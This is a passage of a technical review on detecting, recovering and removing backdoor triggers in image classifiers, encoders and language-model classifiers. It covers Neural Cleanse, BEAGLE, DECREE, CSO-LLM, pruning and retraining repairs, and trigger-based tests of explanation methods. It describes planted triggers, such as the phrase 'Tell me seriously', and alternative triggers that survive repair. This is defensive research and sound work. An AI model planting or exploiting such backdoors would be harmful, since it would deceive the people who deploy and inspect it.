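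CEPA calculates an anomaly index for each of these two measures. The table shows the results for five CIFAR-10 models, using two layers. The chessboard is a very faint pattern over the whole image.

| Layer and measure | Patch | Blend | Warping | Chessboard | No backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, length | 27.47 | 7.25 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 0.50 |
| Layer 5, ratio | 2.54 | 2.25 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 0.23 |
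| Layer 13, length | 9.13 | 3.91 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Layer 13, ratio | 3.58 | 1.71 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 2.02 |

Layer 5 clearly separates the backdoored models from the clean one, but layer 13 misses the chessboard trigger. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest using several layers and flagging a model if any index reaches 2. That rule would flag the clean model in the table, which has an index of 2.02. With only one model per attack, the experiment also provides little evidence of how often CEPA would be wrong.

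Scanning one of these models took about two hours, while training it took about 20 minutes. Scanning a model with 100 classes took about 40 hours.

CEPA is more interpretable than the other feature-based methods because it still produces an explicit change to each image. When the planted trigger was a patch, the recovered changes looked different from it but were in the same place. An inspector has to compare many images to see this, because each image has its own change, with small values that can extend over the whole picture.

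### Learning the form from captured images

When a defender has saved triggered images from an attack they caught, the BEAGLE method of Cheng and colleagues can use about ten of them, along with 100 clean images, to work out what form the trigger takes. The defender can then scan other models for the same kind of backdoor without any triggered images from those models.

BEAGLE splits each captured image into a clean version and a trigger. To do this, it removes a rough guess at the trigger, uses a generative network to restore a natural-looking image, and compares this image with the captured one to improve the guess. The recovered trigger must also work on other clean images, and the model must classify the restored image correctly.

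BEAGLE tries two forms of trigger. One is the usual mask and pattern. The other calculates each new pixel from the 3 by 3 block around the old one:

$$x'_{ij} = b_{ij} + \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} w_{ij,pq}\; x_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

A simple colour filter needs only the central weight and the constant $b_{ij}$. Giving the left neighbour a weight of 1 and the others 0 shifts the image one pixel to the right. The formula can therefore imitate both filters and small warps. On a 32 by 32 colour image, the formula has 30,720 adjustable values, compared with 4,096 for a mask and pattern, so BEAGLE penalizes differences between the weights of nearby pixels.

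The next step is to describe what the recovered triggers have in common, which is necessary because attackers use different triggers in different models. For the polygon patches in TrojAI, the average mask size was 1,317 pixels, with a standard deviation of 284. The resulting scanner penalizes masks smaller than 1,033 or larger than 1,600 pixels, whereas Neural Cleanse always favors smaller masks. For warps, applying the recovered triggers directly to new models gave the correct classification for only 58 percent of the models, while the scanner built from those triggers was correct for 95 percent.

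In a larger test on CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues added the learned descriptions to ABS. Detection accuracy rose from 58 to 93 percent for warping, from 50 to 90 percent for a periodic signal and from 85 to 93 percent for blended pictures. However, the flexible formula also finds triggers in clean models. For warping, the average success rate of these triggers rose from 20 to 80 percent, close to the 88 percent at which ABS flags a model. The test also assumed that the defender already had examples of every kind of attack in the collection.

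BEAGLE gives the defender more information than a search that uses only clean images. For each captured attack image, it shows what the picture probably looked like before the attack and what the attacker changed, including the location of the trigger if it is a patch. A warp trigger shows up as a set of small local distortions, which are easier to see in a picture of the differences than in the model's weights.

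### Encoders without class labels

Many developers now start from an image encoder, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images should have similar embeddings, and the developer can train a small classifier on these embeddings. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger gives any image an embedding close to one the attacker chose. The encoder has no classes, so the inspector can't search for a trigger for each class.

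Scanning a classifier built on a backdoored encoder may not reveal the backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) backdoored an encoder so that its output for triggered images resembled its output for a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18 for a digit classifier built on this encoder, but 1.23 for a classifier of everyday objects and 1.49 for a classifier of traffic signs, because neither had a class for the digit one.

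Their method, DECREE, looks for the smallest trigger that makes the embeddings of different images alike:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \|m\|_1 \quad\text{so that the average similarity of the stamped images' embeddings exceeds } 0.99$$

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. In one backdoored encoder, the planted trigger raised the average similarity of 1,024 images from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. (The printed formulas use a mask that marks the pixels to keep, so minimizing it would make the trigger as large as possible. The rest of the paper makes clear that the replaced area should be small.)

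DECREE flags an encoder if the trigger's size is less than 10 percent of the maximum. It needs a fixed limit because an encoder has no classes to compare. In tests by Feng and colleagues, it flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds because it required only one search.

DECREE still produces a mask that a person can look at, but the mask doesn't show what the attacker wanted triggered images to resemble. The method solves the problem of missing labels but keeps the assumption that the trigger is a small fixed patch. Feng and colleagues report that it may fail on triggers that cover the whole image.

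### From masks to words

In a text classifier, a trigger can be a word or phrase added to the input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The trigger's pattern is then a choice of tokens, and its length in tokens replaces the mask size. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token sequences, too many to try.

Gradients can't guide this choice directly. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a gradient shows how to change those numbers to favour the target class, but the new numbers usually belong to no token. For example, there is no token halfway between "seriously" and "honestly". One older method, DBS, searches over weighted mixtures of tokens. Another, UAT, uses the gradient to estimate which real token would help most.

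A second problem is that ordinary words can make a planted trigger hard to find. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes the model towards "positive" even if nobody has planted a backdoor. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to classify film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously". They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each moved negative reviews towards "positive". The planted word "seriously" came 830th, far behind words such as "Effective" and "infectious".

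Their remedy is a penalty on tokens that act like ordinary evidence for the class. For a candidate trigger $z$, the search minimizes

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

$M_t$ is the average probability of the true class minus that of the target class, so it is low if the trigger works. Inside the model, the trigger moves a text in some direction, and $C_t$ is the average cosine of the angle between that direction and the direction from the text to real examples of the target class. With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or 5.8. The planted word rises from 830th place to second.

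This class-subspace method, CSO, comes from work on image classifiers. Li, Yang and colleagues describe a 2026 study that added a similar penalty to Neural Cleanse and two other detectors. The penalty makes a clean class much harder to reach, because only that class's ordinary features lead there, but it leaves the backdoor's shortcut largely intact. With the penalty, all three detectors found more backdoors and raised fewer false alarms.

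For text, the search keeps the 20 best single tokens, combines each with all other tokens in every order, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when a longer trigger brings little improvement. The table shows how many planted tokens the search recovered in ten versions of Qwen3-4B that sort questions into seven topics. One trigger was the single token "mb", and the other was "Tell me seriously", which has three tokens, so there were 30 to recover. The attacker changed the labels of the poisoned texts in half of the tests and left them correct in the other half.

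| Method | One token, labels correct | One token, labels changed | Three tokens, labels correct | Three tokens, labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Same search without the penalty | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| UAT | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DBS | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The penalty makes no difference here for the single rare token, but it is decisive for the phrase made of ordinary words. Across the models and datasets tested, CSO-LLM recovered 8 to 10 of 10 tokens for the short trigger and 22 to 30 of 30 for the long one. The size of its lead over the search without the penalty is less certain, because the paper prints identical results for that search in three combinations of model and dataset, which suggests a copying error.

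Recovering the words is slow. On a smaller model with two classes, the search took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on an A100 graphics card. A faster version, which optimizes the numbers inside the model instead of choosing tokens, took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well. Because it returns only numbers, the inspector learns which class is suspicious but not which phrase to look for.

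A list of words also can't describe a trigger such as a biblical writing style or a particular sentence structure. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose ways to rewrite texts, then improves the proposals based on the suspect model's responses. The result is a readable instruction, such as one to insert the token "cf". However, the method needs the poisoned training set, which an inspector with only the finished model doesn't have.

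CSO-LLM works on language models that choose from a fixed set of one-token answers. Its designers describe recovering triggers from models that write free text as a much more ambitious goal. Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection in large language models an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, with no fixed words to recover.

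## Checking the recovered trigger and repairing the model

When the outlier test flags a class, the inspector has a mask and a pattern that send clean images to that class. How useful they are for repairing the model depends on how closely they match the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues could measure the match because they had the planted triggers for all six of their backdoored models. An inspector has only the recovered trigger, but can use these measurements to judge how far to trust it.

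### Comparing the recovered and planted triggers

Wang and colleagues compared the recovered triggers with the planted ones by success rate, appearance and activity inside the network. The attack success rate was above 97.5 percent for every recovered trigger and above 97.0 percent for every planted one. Since the search optimizes for success, the recovered triggers' high rates show that it converged, but not that it found the attacker's pattern.

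In the four models the team had poisoned, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted white square and looked roughly like it, though on colour images many of its pixels were not white. In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered trigger differed from the planted one in both location and appearance.

The researchers ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on triggered images than on clean ones. The attack still worked when they set all but the top 1 percent to zero, so those neurons were enough to operate the backdoor. Stamping the recovered trigger on clean images made the top 1 percent 3.5 to 7.3 times as active on average.

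An appendix reports a stricter test. The top 1 percent of neurons are selected separately for each trigger, and the number in both sets is divided by the number in at least one of them. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no neurons.

| Model | Planted mask size | Recovered mask size | Activity with recovered trigger, as a share of that with planted trigger | Overlap of neurons |
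|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 89% | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 89% | 0.89 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 86% | 0.58 |
| Faces, 65 people (PubFig) | 576 | 171 | 74% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 47% | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 50% | 0.12 |

For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.89 means they share about 94 percent of their neurons, and an overlap of 0.10 means they share about 19 percent. Therefore, in the Trojan Attack models, the two triggers lead to the same class largely through different neurons.

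Size is a less reliable sign of a match. Wang and colleagues describe the recovered trigger for PubFig as slightly smaller than the planted one, but its mask is only 30 percent as large. The two triggers still activate mostly the same neurons.

Appearance is also hard to judge without the original. Reese and colleagues note that recovered triggers often lack recognizable features. The TrojAI test team tried to make them clearer with an image generator and entered the method in a 2024 competition, where 100 survey participants had to pick the planted trigger from eight options. For a clownfish, 92 percent chose correctly, but for an elephant-skin texture only 5 percent did, fewer than the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. The software's description of that trigger was a plate of food with a banana, so making a recovered trigger look more natural can also make it misleading.

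### Why they differ, and what the recovered trigger explains

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. The model may not learn the exact shape and colour of the planted trigger, so a slightly different pattern can activate the backdoor more effectively. The search also penalizes mask size, so it removes pixels that the backdoor does not need.

Suppose a model has learned to respond whenever at least ten pixels in the corner are white. The planted square has sixteen white pixels, but the search can drop six of them without lowering the success rate. The recovered trigger is then smaller than the planted square, even though the model also responds to the whole square. The off-white pixels fit the first reason better, because the penalty depends only on the mask, not the pattern's colours.

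For the Trojan Attack models, the researchers add that tuning particular neurons to the trigger also affects other neurons, so a wider range of patterns can produce the target class. The search returns a small one.

A recovered trigger is therefore good evidence of which class has the shortcut, unless it is a natural trigger. It does not establish what the attacker's pattern looked like or which neurons respond to that pattern. It is a good guide to both in the traffic-sign model, but in Trojan Square, an inspector who treated it as a full explanation of the backdoor would look for the wrong pattern and disable the wrong neurons.

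### Filtering inputs and pruning neurons

The 2019 paper tests three ways to use the recovered trigger against the backdoor. The quickest is a filter that leaves the model unchanged. It measures the average activity of the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger and rejects any image for which this activity is too high.

With the threshold set to reject 5 percent of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.63 percent of triggered images in the four models that Wang and colleagues had poisoned, but 4.3 and 28.5 percent in the two Trojan Attack models. Rejecting one clean image in twenty is also a considerable drawback, so the filter makes most sense as a temporary measure while someone repairs the model.

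Pruning permanently sets the output of selected neurons to zero. The program starts with the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger and continues until that trigger stops working. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30 percent of the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate from 97.40 percent to nearly 0, but accuracy on clean images fell by 5.06 percentage points. The top 1 percent of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but pruning only those would not have stopped it, because lower-ranked neurons could also activate it.

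How much pruning reduces clean accuracy depends on the layer. In the model for 1,283 faces, pruning the second-to-last layer lowered attack success to 1.6 percent but also cut clean accuracy from 97.55 to 81.4 percent. That layer has only 160 neurons, and the model used many of them for both normal recognition and the backdoor. Pruning the last convolutional layer lowered attack success to below 1 percent in all four poisoned models and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

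Pruning failed on Trojan Square. With 30 percent of the neurons removed, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1 percent of the time, but the planted one still worked 87.3 percent of the time. An inspector could measure only the recovered trigger's success rate and might conclude that the repair had almost succeeded.

### Retraining with the correct labels

The third repair trains the model to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues took 10 percent of the original training images (all of them for PubFig, which has few) and stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of these, keeping the correct labels. They then trained the model on this set for one epoch, a single pass through the images. The table shows the planted trigger's success rate before and after, along with a control retrained on clean images alone.

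| Model | Before | After retraining with the recovered trigger | After retraining on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| Faces, 65 people (PubFig) | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

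For the four poisoned models, the control shows that the repair depended on the recovered trigger. For the Trojan Attack models, training on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor's effect, so the good results there don't show that the recovered trigger matched the planted one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this attack depends on precise changes to a few neurons, which ordinary training easily disturbs.

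The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, for traffic signs. A success rate of 6.70 percent is low, but predictions spread evenly over 1,283 people would land on the target less than 0.1 percent of the time, so some of the backdoor probably remained. Retraining with the planted trigger instead of the recovered one reduced the rate to 0, so the mismatch between the two triggers made the repair less effective.

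One round of repair may also miss other triggers. In another traffic-sign model, the team planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class. One round of searching and retraining found and removed only one of them, but three rounds brought the success rates of all nine below 5 percent.

Repair can work even when detection fails. When every traffic-sign class had its own trigger, no class stood out in the outlier test, but the search still recovered the triggers. Retraining against all of them reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83 percent. Someone who distrusts a model can therefore retrain it against the recovered triggers for all classes without first deciding which classes are suspicious.

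### Other patterns that activate the backdoor

These tests count a repair as successful when the planted trigger stops working, which is not enough if other patterns can activate the same backdoor. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) showed that someone without the planted trigger can construct alternative patches that work as well or better. Patches derived from a handful of images worked across the test set.

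*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) found that repaired models can retain much of the internal activity associated with a backdoor even when its original trigger no longer works.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that many different patterns lead to the same region of a model's feature space, the space of values in an internal layer. If so, a repair can stop one pattern from leading to that region while others still do. They searched for small changes to an image that make the model predict the target class and shift its features in the same direction as the planted trigger.

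Their experiments cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with the networks ResNet-18 and VGG-19. The planted triggers were a patch, a blended picture, a warp, and a pattern that differs for each image. The team tested three repairs:

- retraining on triggered images with correct labels, as in Neural Cleanse but with the planted trigger
- NAD, which retrains the model to match the internal attention maps of a clean network
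- BAN, which retrains the model while disturbing its neurons in the way most likely to cause errors

The table gives success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after the last two repairs. Chance is about 10 percent.

| Planted trigger | After BAN: planted | After BAN: alternative | After NAD: planted | After NAD: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Blended picture | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
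| Warp | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Different for each image | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

Abad and colleagues write that alternative triggers succeed more than 90 percent of the time even after defences have reduced the planted trigger's success rate to chance, but the results for BAN and NAD are lower. The team did find rates above 90 percent when they retrained models on the alternative triggers and then searched for new ones. On CIFAR-10, the new triggers worked at least 95 percent of the time for three of the four kinds of backdoor.

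### Alternative triggers or ordinary adversarial examples

Adversarial examples can also make a model without a backdoor predict a chosen class. To show that the alternative patterns use the backdoor, one would run the same search on clean models and find that it works much less well. Abad and colleagues do not report this comparison. For their clean-model baseline, they stamp the *planted* triggers on images and get success rates near chance (about 10 percent on CIFAR-10, 1 percent on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 percent on TinyImageNet). This confirms that clean models don't respond to the planted triggers, but it doesn't test the alternative patterns.

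Other results in the paper strengthen the objection. A standard adversarial attack aims only for the target class and ignores the backdoor's direction. With the same limit on pixel changes, its success rate on ResNet-18 equalled or exceeded that of the new search in all twelve combinations of dataset and backdoor. For the warp on CIFAR-10, the planted trigger worked only 60 percent of the time, while the alternative patterns worked every time. Patterns that outperform the planted trigger by this much may be exploiting other weaknesses too.

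Abad and colleagues answer that their search aligns the features more closely with the backdoor's direction than the standard attack does. But the search rewards this alignment, so the result follows partly from the search's objective. Moving features in that direction also raises the target class's score, which any successful attack on that class must do. At one point the paper defines the backdoor region as all features that the model assigns to the target class, which would include those of genuine members of the class.

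The alternative patterns also differ from one image to the next. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that one alternative pattern working on many images would be much stronger evidence, and they leave the search for such a pattern to future work.

Sun and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because their patches work across images and their method did not break the clean classifiers they tried it on. However, the method relies on a person to choose promising regions by eye, and they concede that their expertise may have biased the results. They also studied patches in unrepaired models.

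Together, the two studies make it likely that a backdoored model accepts many triggers besides the planted one. They do not establish how much of the weakness Abad and colleagues found after repair comes from the backdoor. Either way, a low success rate for one trigger is not enough to show that a repaired model is safe.

### How many queries it takes to find a working trigger

If many triggers work, an inspector doesn't need to find the one the attacker used. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, study how many queries it takes to find any trigger whose success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Their inspector can only submit stamped images and see the predicted labels.

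One of their results covers random sampling from a list of candidate triggers. Suppose 1 percent of the candidates work, no candidate's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the threshold, and the inspector wants a 95 percent chance of success. Their formula gives 369 candidates tested on 515 images each, or about 190,000 queries. If 10 percent of the candidates work, 14,800 queries are enough. In both cases, fewer queries might also work.

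The main result concerns an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers. It assumes that the inspector knows the target class, has unlimited computing power, and knows how each of $H$ possible models would respond to every candidate trigger. The only unknown is which of these models is under inspection.

Hwang and Seok construct two families of such models. Each model has exactly one working trigger, and the success rates are identical in both families. Each query also returns each label equally often across the possible models. The families differ only in which wrong label each model returns when a trigger fails.

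In the first family, the wrong labels work like binary digits, and a well-chosen query can rule out half of the main group of possible models. In the second, an unlucky inspector rules out only one model at a time from a large group. The minimum numbers of queries that guarantee success, for families of at least 12 models, are

$$Q_{\text{first}} = \log_2\frac{2H}{3}, \qquad Q_{\text{second}} = \frac{H}{3} - 1$$

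With 48 possible models, this gives 5 queries for the first family and 15 for the second. With 3,072 possible models, it gives 11 and 1,023. If the inspector learns only whether the answer was the target class, the wrong labels no longer help, and each family of 48 requires 47 queries.

The researchers also trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to behave in these ways, in families of 12, 24 and 48 models. All 6,048 responses they checked matched the design, so the calculated minimums apply to these networks exactly. But they had trained the networks to give particular wrong labels to failed triggers. The result proves that attack success rates alone cannot determine how hard a working trigger is to recover. It does not estimate how hard recovery is for ordinary backdoors, and it places no limit on methods that use gradients, such as Neural Cleanse.

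### What TrojAI found about removal

TrojAI added repair to its goals in 2022. Reese and colleagues score a repair by its fidelity, which combines the reduction in attack success with the accuracy that remains:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

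For clean models, the first factor is set to 1, so the score reflects only whether the repair harmed them. The retrained traffic-sign model from 2019 would score 0.96. The choice of trigger affects the first factor, which for the pruned Trojan Square model is 0.13 with the planted trigger but about 0.90 with the recovered one.

In an image-classification round of June 2024, a simple method that pruned weights scored 0.52. A method from SRI International scored 0.79 when it rejected suspicious images and 0.97 when it corrected the model's internal activity, although the text of the report gives 0.94 for the second version. SRI's method uses a second network, trained on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. It compares the activity caused by each new image with the activity caused by 300 reference images. The correction happens while the model is running and doesn't change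 its weights, so the backdoor remains for anyone who uses the model without the second network.

Other TrojAI methods change the weights without a recovered trigger, so they avoid the problem of a poor match. Selective Amnesia first trains the model on randomly labelled clean images until it loses both its normal ability and the backdoor, then restores the normal ability with a small set of correctly labelled images. ETF-FT replaces the weights of the last layer with a fixed symmetrical arrangement and retrains the rest of the model on clean data. Reese and colleagues consider both methods promising.

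Reese and colleagues nevertheless call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods tested in the programme can reduce the threat, but none can guarantee that a repaired model is free of backdoors. They recommend both filtering suspicious inputs with a lightweight method and repairing the model. They also call for methods with provable guarantees, which would not depend on having tested the right trigger.

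## Using planted triggers to test explanations

Explanations are hard to check because nobody normally knows what a network relied on for a particular prediction, but planting a trigger provides a known cause. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) gives the example of a model that labels any image containing a yellow square "tench", a kind of fish. If the model labels a photograph "harvester" but switches to "tench" when the square is added, the square caused the change. A good explanation should therefore highlight the square, but the heatmap in the paper highlights the hay instead.

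### Overlap and recovery

An experimenter who has planted a trigger can test an explanation method in four steps:

1. Stamp the trigger on test images and keep those that the model assigns to the target class.
2. Compute an explanation of that answer for each image and turn it into a region.
3. Measure how much the region overlaps with the trigger.
4. Restore the original pixels inside the region and check whether the model returns to the true label.

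Overlap is the area that the region and the trigger share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. This is the same measure used earlier for sets of neurons. The recovery rate is the fraction of images that regain their true label in step 4.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the trigger is a 20-by-20-pixel square, and the explanation marks a 50-by-50-pixel square that contains it. The overlap is only 400/2,500, or 0.16, but restoring the marked region removes the whole trigger. If the explanation instead marks 70 percent of the trigger and nothing else, the overlap is 0.70, but the remaining 120 pixels may keep the backdoor active.

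Step 4 is a deletion test with an ideal fill, because the original photograph supplies exactly the pixels that the trigger covered. A grey or blurred fill would create images unlike those in the training set. But only the experimenter has the original photograph, so an inspector who finds a suspicious image can't run this test.

### Seven methods on 36 models

Lin and colleagues planted triggers in 36 ImageNet models with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet architectures. Half of the models had one target class, and the trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes each, with small triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. They computed explanations for 100 test images.

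Four of the seven methods use gradients: plain backpropagation, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and a combination of the last two. The other three, occlusion, feature ablation and LIME, alter parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. None of the seven learns a mask by optimization, so the study didn't test mask explanations.

A few cases show how much the results vary:

| Network and trigger | Method | Overlap | Recovery rate |
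|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 20-pixel square in the corner | Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16, 40-pixel square in the corner | Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| VGG-16, 60-pixel square in the corner | Occlusion | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| VGG-16, 60-pixel square at a random position | Occlusion | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| VGG-16, triggers of different shapes in the corner | LIME | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The first two rows have almost the same overlap for opposite reasons. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's region covered the entire trigger and much else. On VGG-16, it marked only a small area inside the trigger, so restoring that area rarely changed the classifier's prediction. Occlusion has trouble with triggers at random positions. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its predefined groups of pixels, which come from sliding a window over the image in fixed steps.

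Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the whole trigger. LIME had the best recovery rate, alone or tied, in 8 of the 18 models with one target and 14 of the 18 with eight. But it did not find the whole trigger reliably. In the models with one target, its average overlap was between 0.31 and 0.57, so the perfect matches they report must have been offset by much worse ones. Its recovery rate was 0.86 to 0.98 for the smallest squares and 0.60 to 0.81 for the largest.

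### How the scoring changes the ranking

To turn a heatmap into a region, Lin and colleagues detected edges in it and drew the smallest rectangle around them all. Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, found three problems with this scoring:

- It ignored the sign of the gradients for some methods but not for others.
- It applied a fixed threshold to heatmaps whose values are not comparable.
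- It scored the rectangle instead of the highlighted pixels, so one stray spot could enlarge the region enormously.

Their version treats the sign the same way for every method and selects as many top pixels as there are in the trigger. If the trigger has nine pixels and six of a heatmap's top nine are inside it, the overlap is 6/12, or 0.50.

Ya and colleagues ran both versions on the same seven methods, using ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. With a square-like trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, LIME's overlap rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Across four triggers, LIME went from joint last place to first. The change in scoring thus had a far larger effect than most differences between methods. But the new version gives every method the size of the trigger, which an inspector would not know.

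*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) also warns that heatmap processing and the choice of which model output to explain can each distort a comparison. It introduces a benchmark called BackX and sets four requirements for a fair test. The test should leave the model unchanged, use inputs like those the model was trained for, have a known right answer, and use measures that respond to differences in explanation quality. Retraining a model without the highlighted pixels fails the first requirement, and greying them out fails the second.

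BackX ranks nine explanation methods using measures that rely on trigger recovery. It explicitly excludes Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks. The closest evidence on learned masks comes from Cognitive Distillation, whose masks revealed patch triggers.

### An imperfect answer key

The main objection to these tests is that the planted trigger may not be the correct explanation. Ya and colleagues point out that a model may learn only part of the trigger, in which case an explanation that correctly marks this part gets a low overlap score.

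Take the earlier example of a model that responds whenever at least ten of the sixteen pixels in a white square are white. Suppose that the original pixels and the fill are dark. A preservation mask needs to keep only ten of the pixels. A deletion mask needs to remove only seven, because nine white pixels are too few to activate the backdoor. Both masks are correct explanations, but neither gets full marks for overlap:

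| Region marked | Overlap | Does restoring it bring back the true label? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole square, 16 pixels | 1.00 | Yes |
| Preservation mask, 10 pixels | 0.63 | Yes |
| Deletion mask, 7 pixels | 0.44 | Yes |
| Any 6 pixels of the square | 0.38 | No |
| An 8 by 8 block containing the square, 64 pixels | 0.25 | Yes |

Scoring by overlap would especially penalize mask explanations, since they look for the smallest region sufficient for the prediction. Real models can respond to only part of a trigger. Lin and colleagues show an AlexNet example in which the highlighted region covered almost the entire trigger, yet the few trigger pixels left after that region was restored still produced the wrong label. Recovered triggers are also often smaller than planted ones.

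Measuring recovery instead of overlap answers much of the objection, because both masks in the example get a perfect score. But so does the 8 by 8 block, and so would a region covering the whole image. Lin and colleagues' third measure is the share of pixels that still differ from the original photograph after restoration, but an oversized region also scores perfectly on that. A fair recovery test therefore has to limit how many pixels each method may restore, or count how many it needs.

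The second problem, which also complicates repair, is that patterns other than the planted trigger can activate the backdoor. Ya and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate triggers for a model and found many that lay far from the planted one but worked better. When they stamped three such triggers on CIFAR-10 images, LIME's overlap was between 0.07 and 0.31, compared with at least 0.96 for the planted triggers.

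This shows that a ranking based on one trigger may not hold for another. It is weaker evidence against the original answer key, because a pattern that isn't in the image can't have caused the prediction.

### Narrowing the backdoor

Ya and colleagues address this by training a model that responds to the planted trigger and to little else. During training, they repeatedly use trigger inversion, with a search similar to Neural Cleanse, to find an effective trigger that overlaps little with the planted one. They then train the model to give the correct label when that trigger is present.

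To check the result, the team searched the finished CIFAR-10 models for triggers with three methods and measured what share of the effective ones overlapped substantially with the planted trigger. The share rose from 42 to 100 percent with Neural Cleanse and from 19 to 83 percent with TABOR, but accuracy on clean images fell from 91.7 to 78.3 percent. Ya and colleagues consider this drop harmless because nobody will deploy these models. However, a model that has lost 13 points of accuracy may not represent the models people want to explain.

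The table shows average ranks by overlap on the traffic-sign models, where 1 is best and 7 is worst:

| Method | Lin and colleagues' scoring | Revised scoring | Revised scoring, other triggers | Revised scoring, narrowed backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.50 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Occlusion | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.25 | 2.75 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Backpropagation | 2.75 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
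| Grad-CAM | 6.50 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |

Narrowing the backdoor did not change the order of the top three methods from what it was under the revised scoring, and the same was true on CIFAR-10. In these experiments, the flaw in the answer key therefore affected the ranking less than the flaws in the scoring did. That might not hold for larger triggers, which leave more room for a model to rely on only part of the trigger.

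### Can people recognize the trigger?

In their 2023 study of red-teaming tools, Casper and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods with a baseline, an edge detector that marks outlines in an image without using the model. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and the trigger's true location for 100 images with patch triggers, on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. LIME and four other methods did slightly better than it on average. None of the 16 methods learns a mask.

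Their study mainly covers tools that synthesize a picture of the trigger from scratch. The researchers planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet model. Four were patches, such as a smiley face that made the model classify any image as a bullfrog. Four were styles, such as redrawing the whole image in the texture of jellybeans. The last four were natural objects, such as a fork, which made the model classify any photograph containing one as a cicada.

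They then tested nine tools, including TABOR. For each trigger, they showed people ten pictures from a tool and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options. Each tool had its own group of 100 people. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. TABOR was among the worst. No tool was successful on the styles. Showing people the pictures from all nine tools together gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin.

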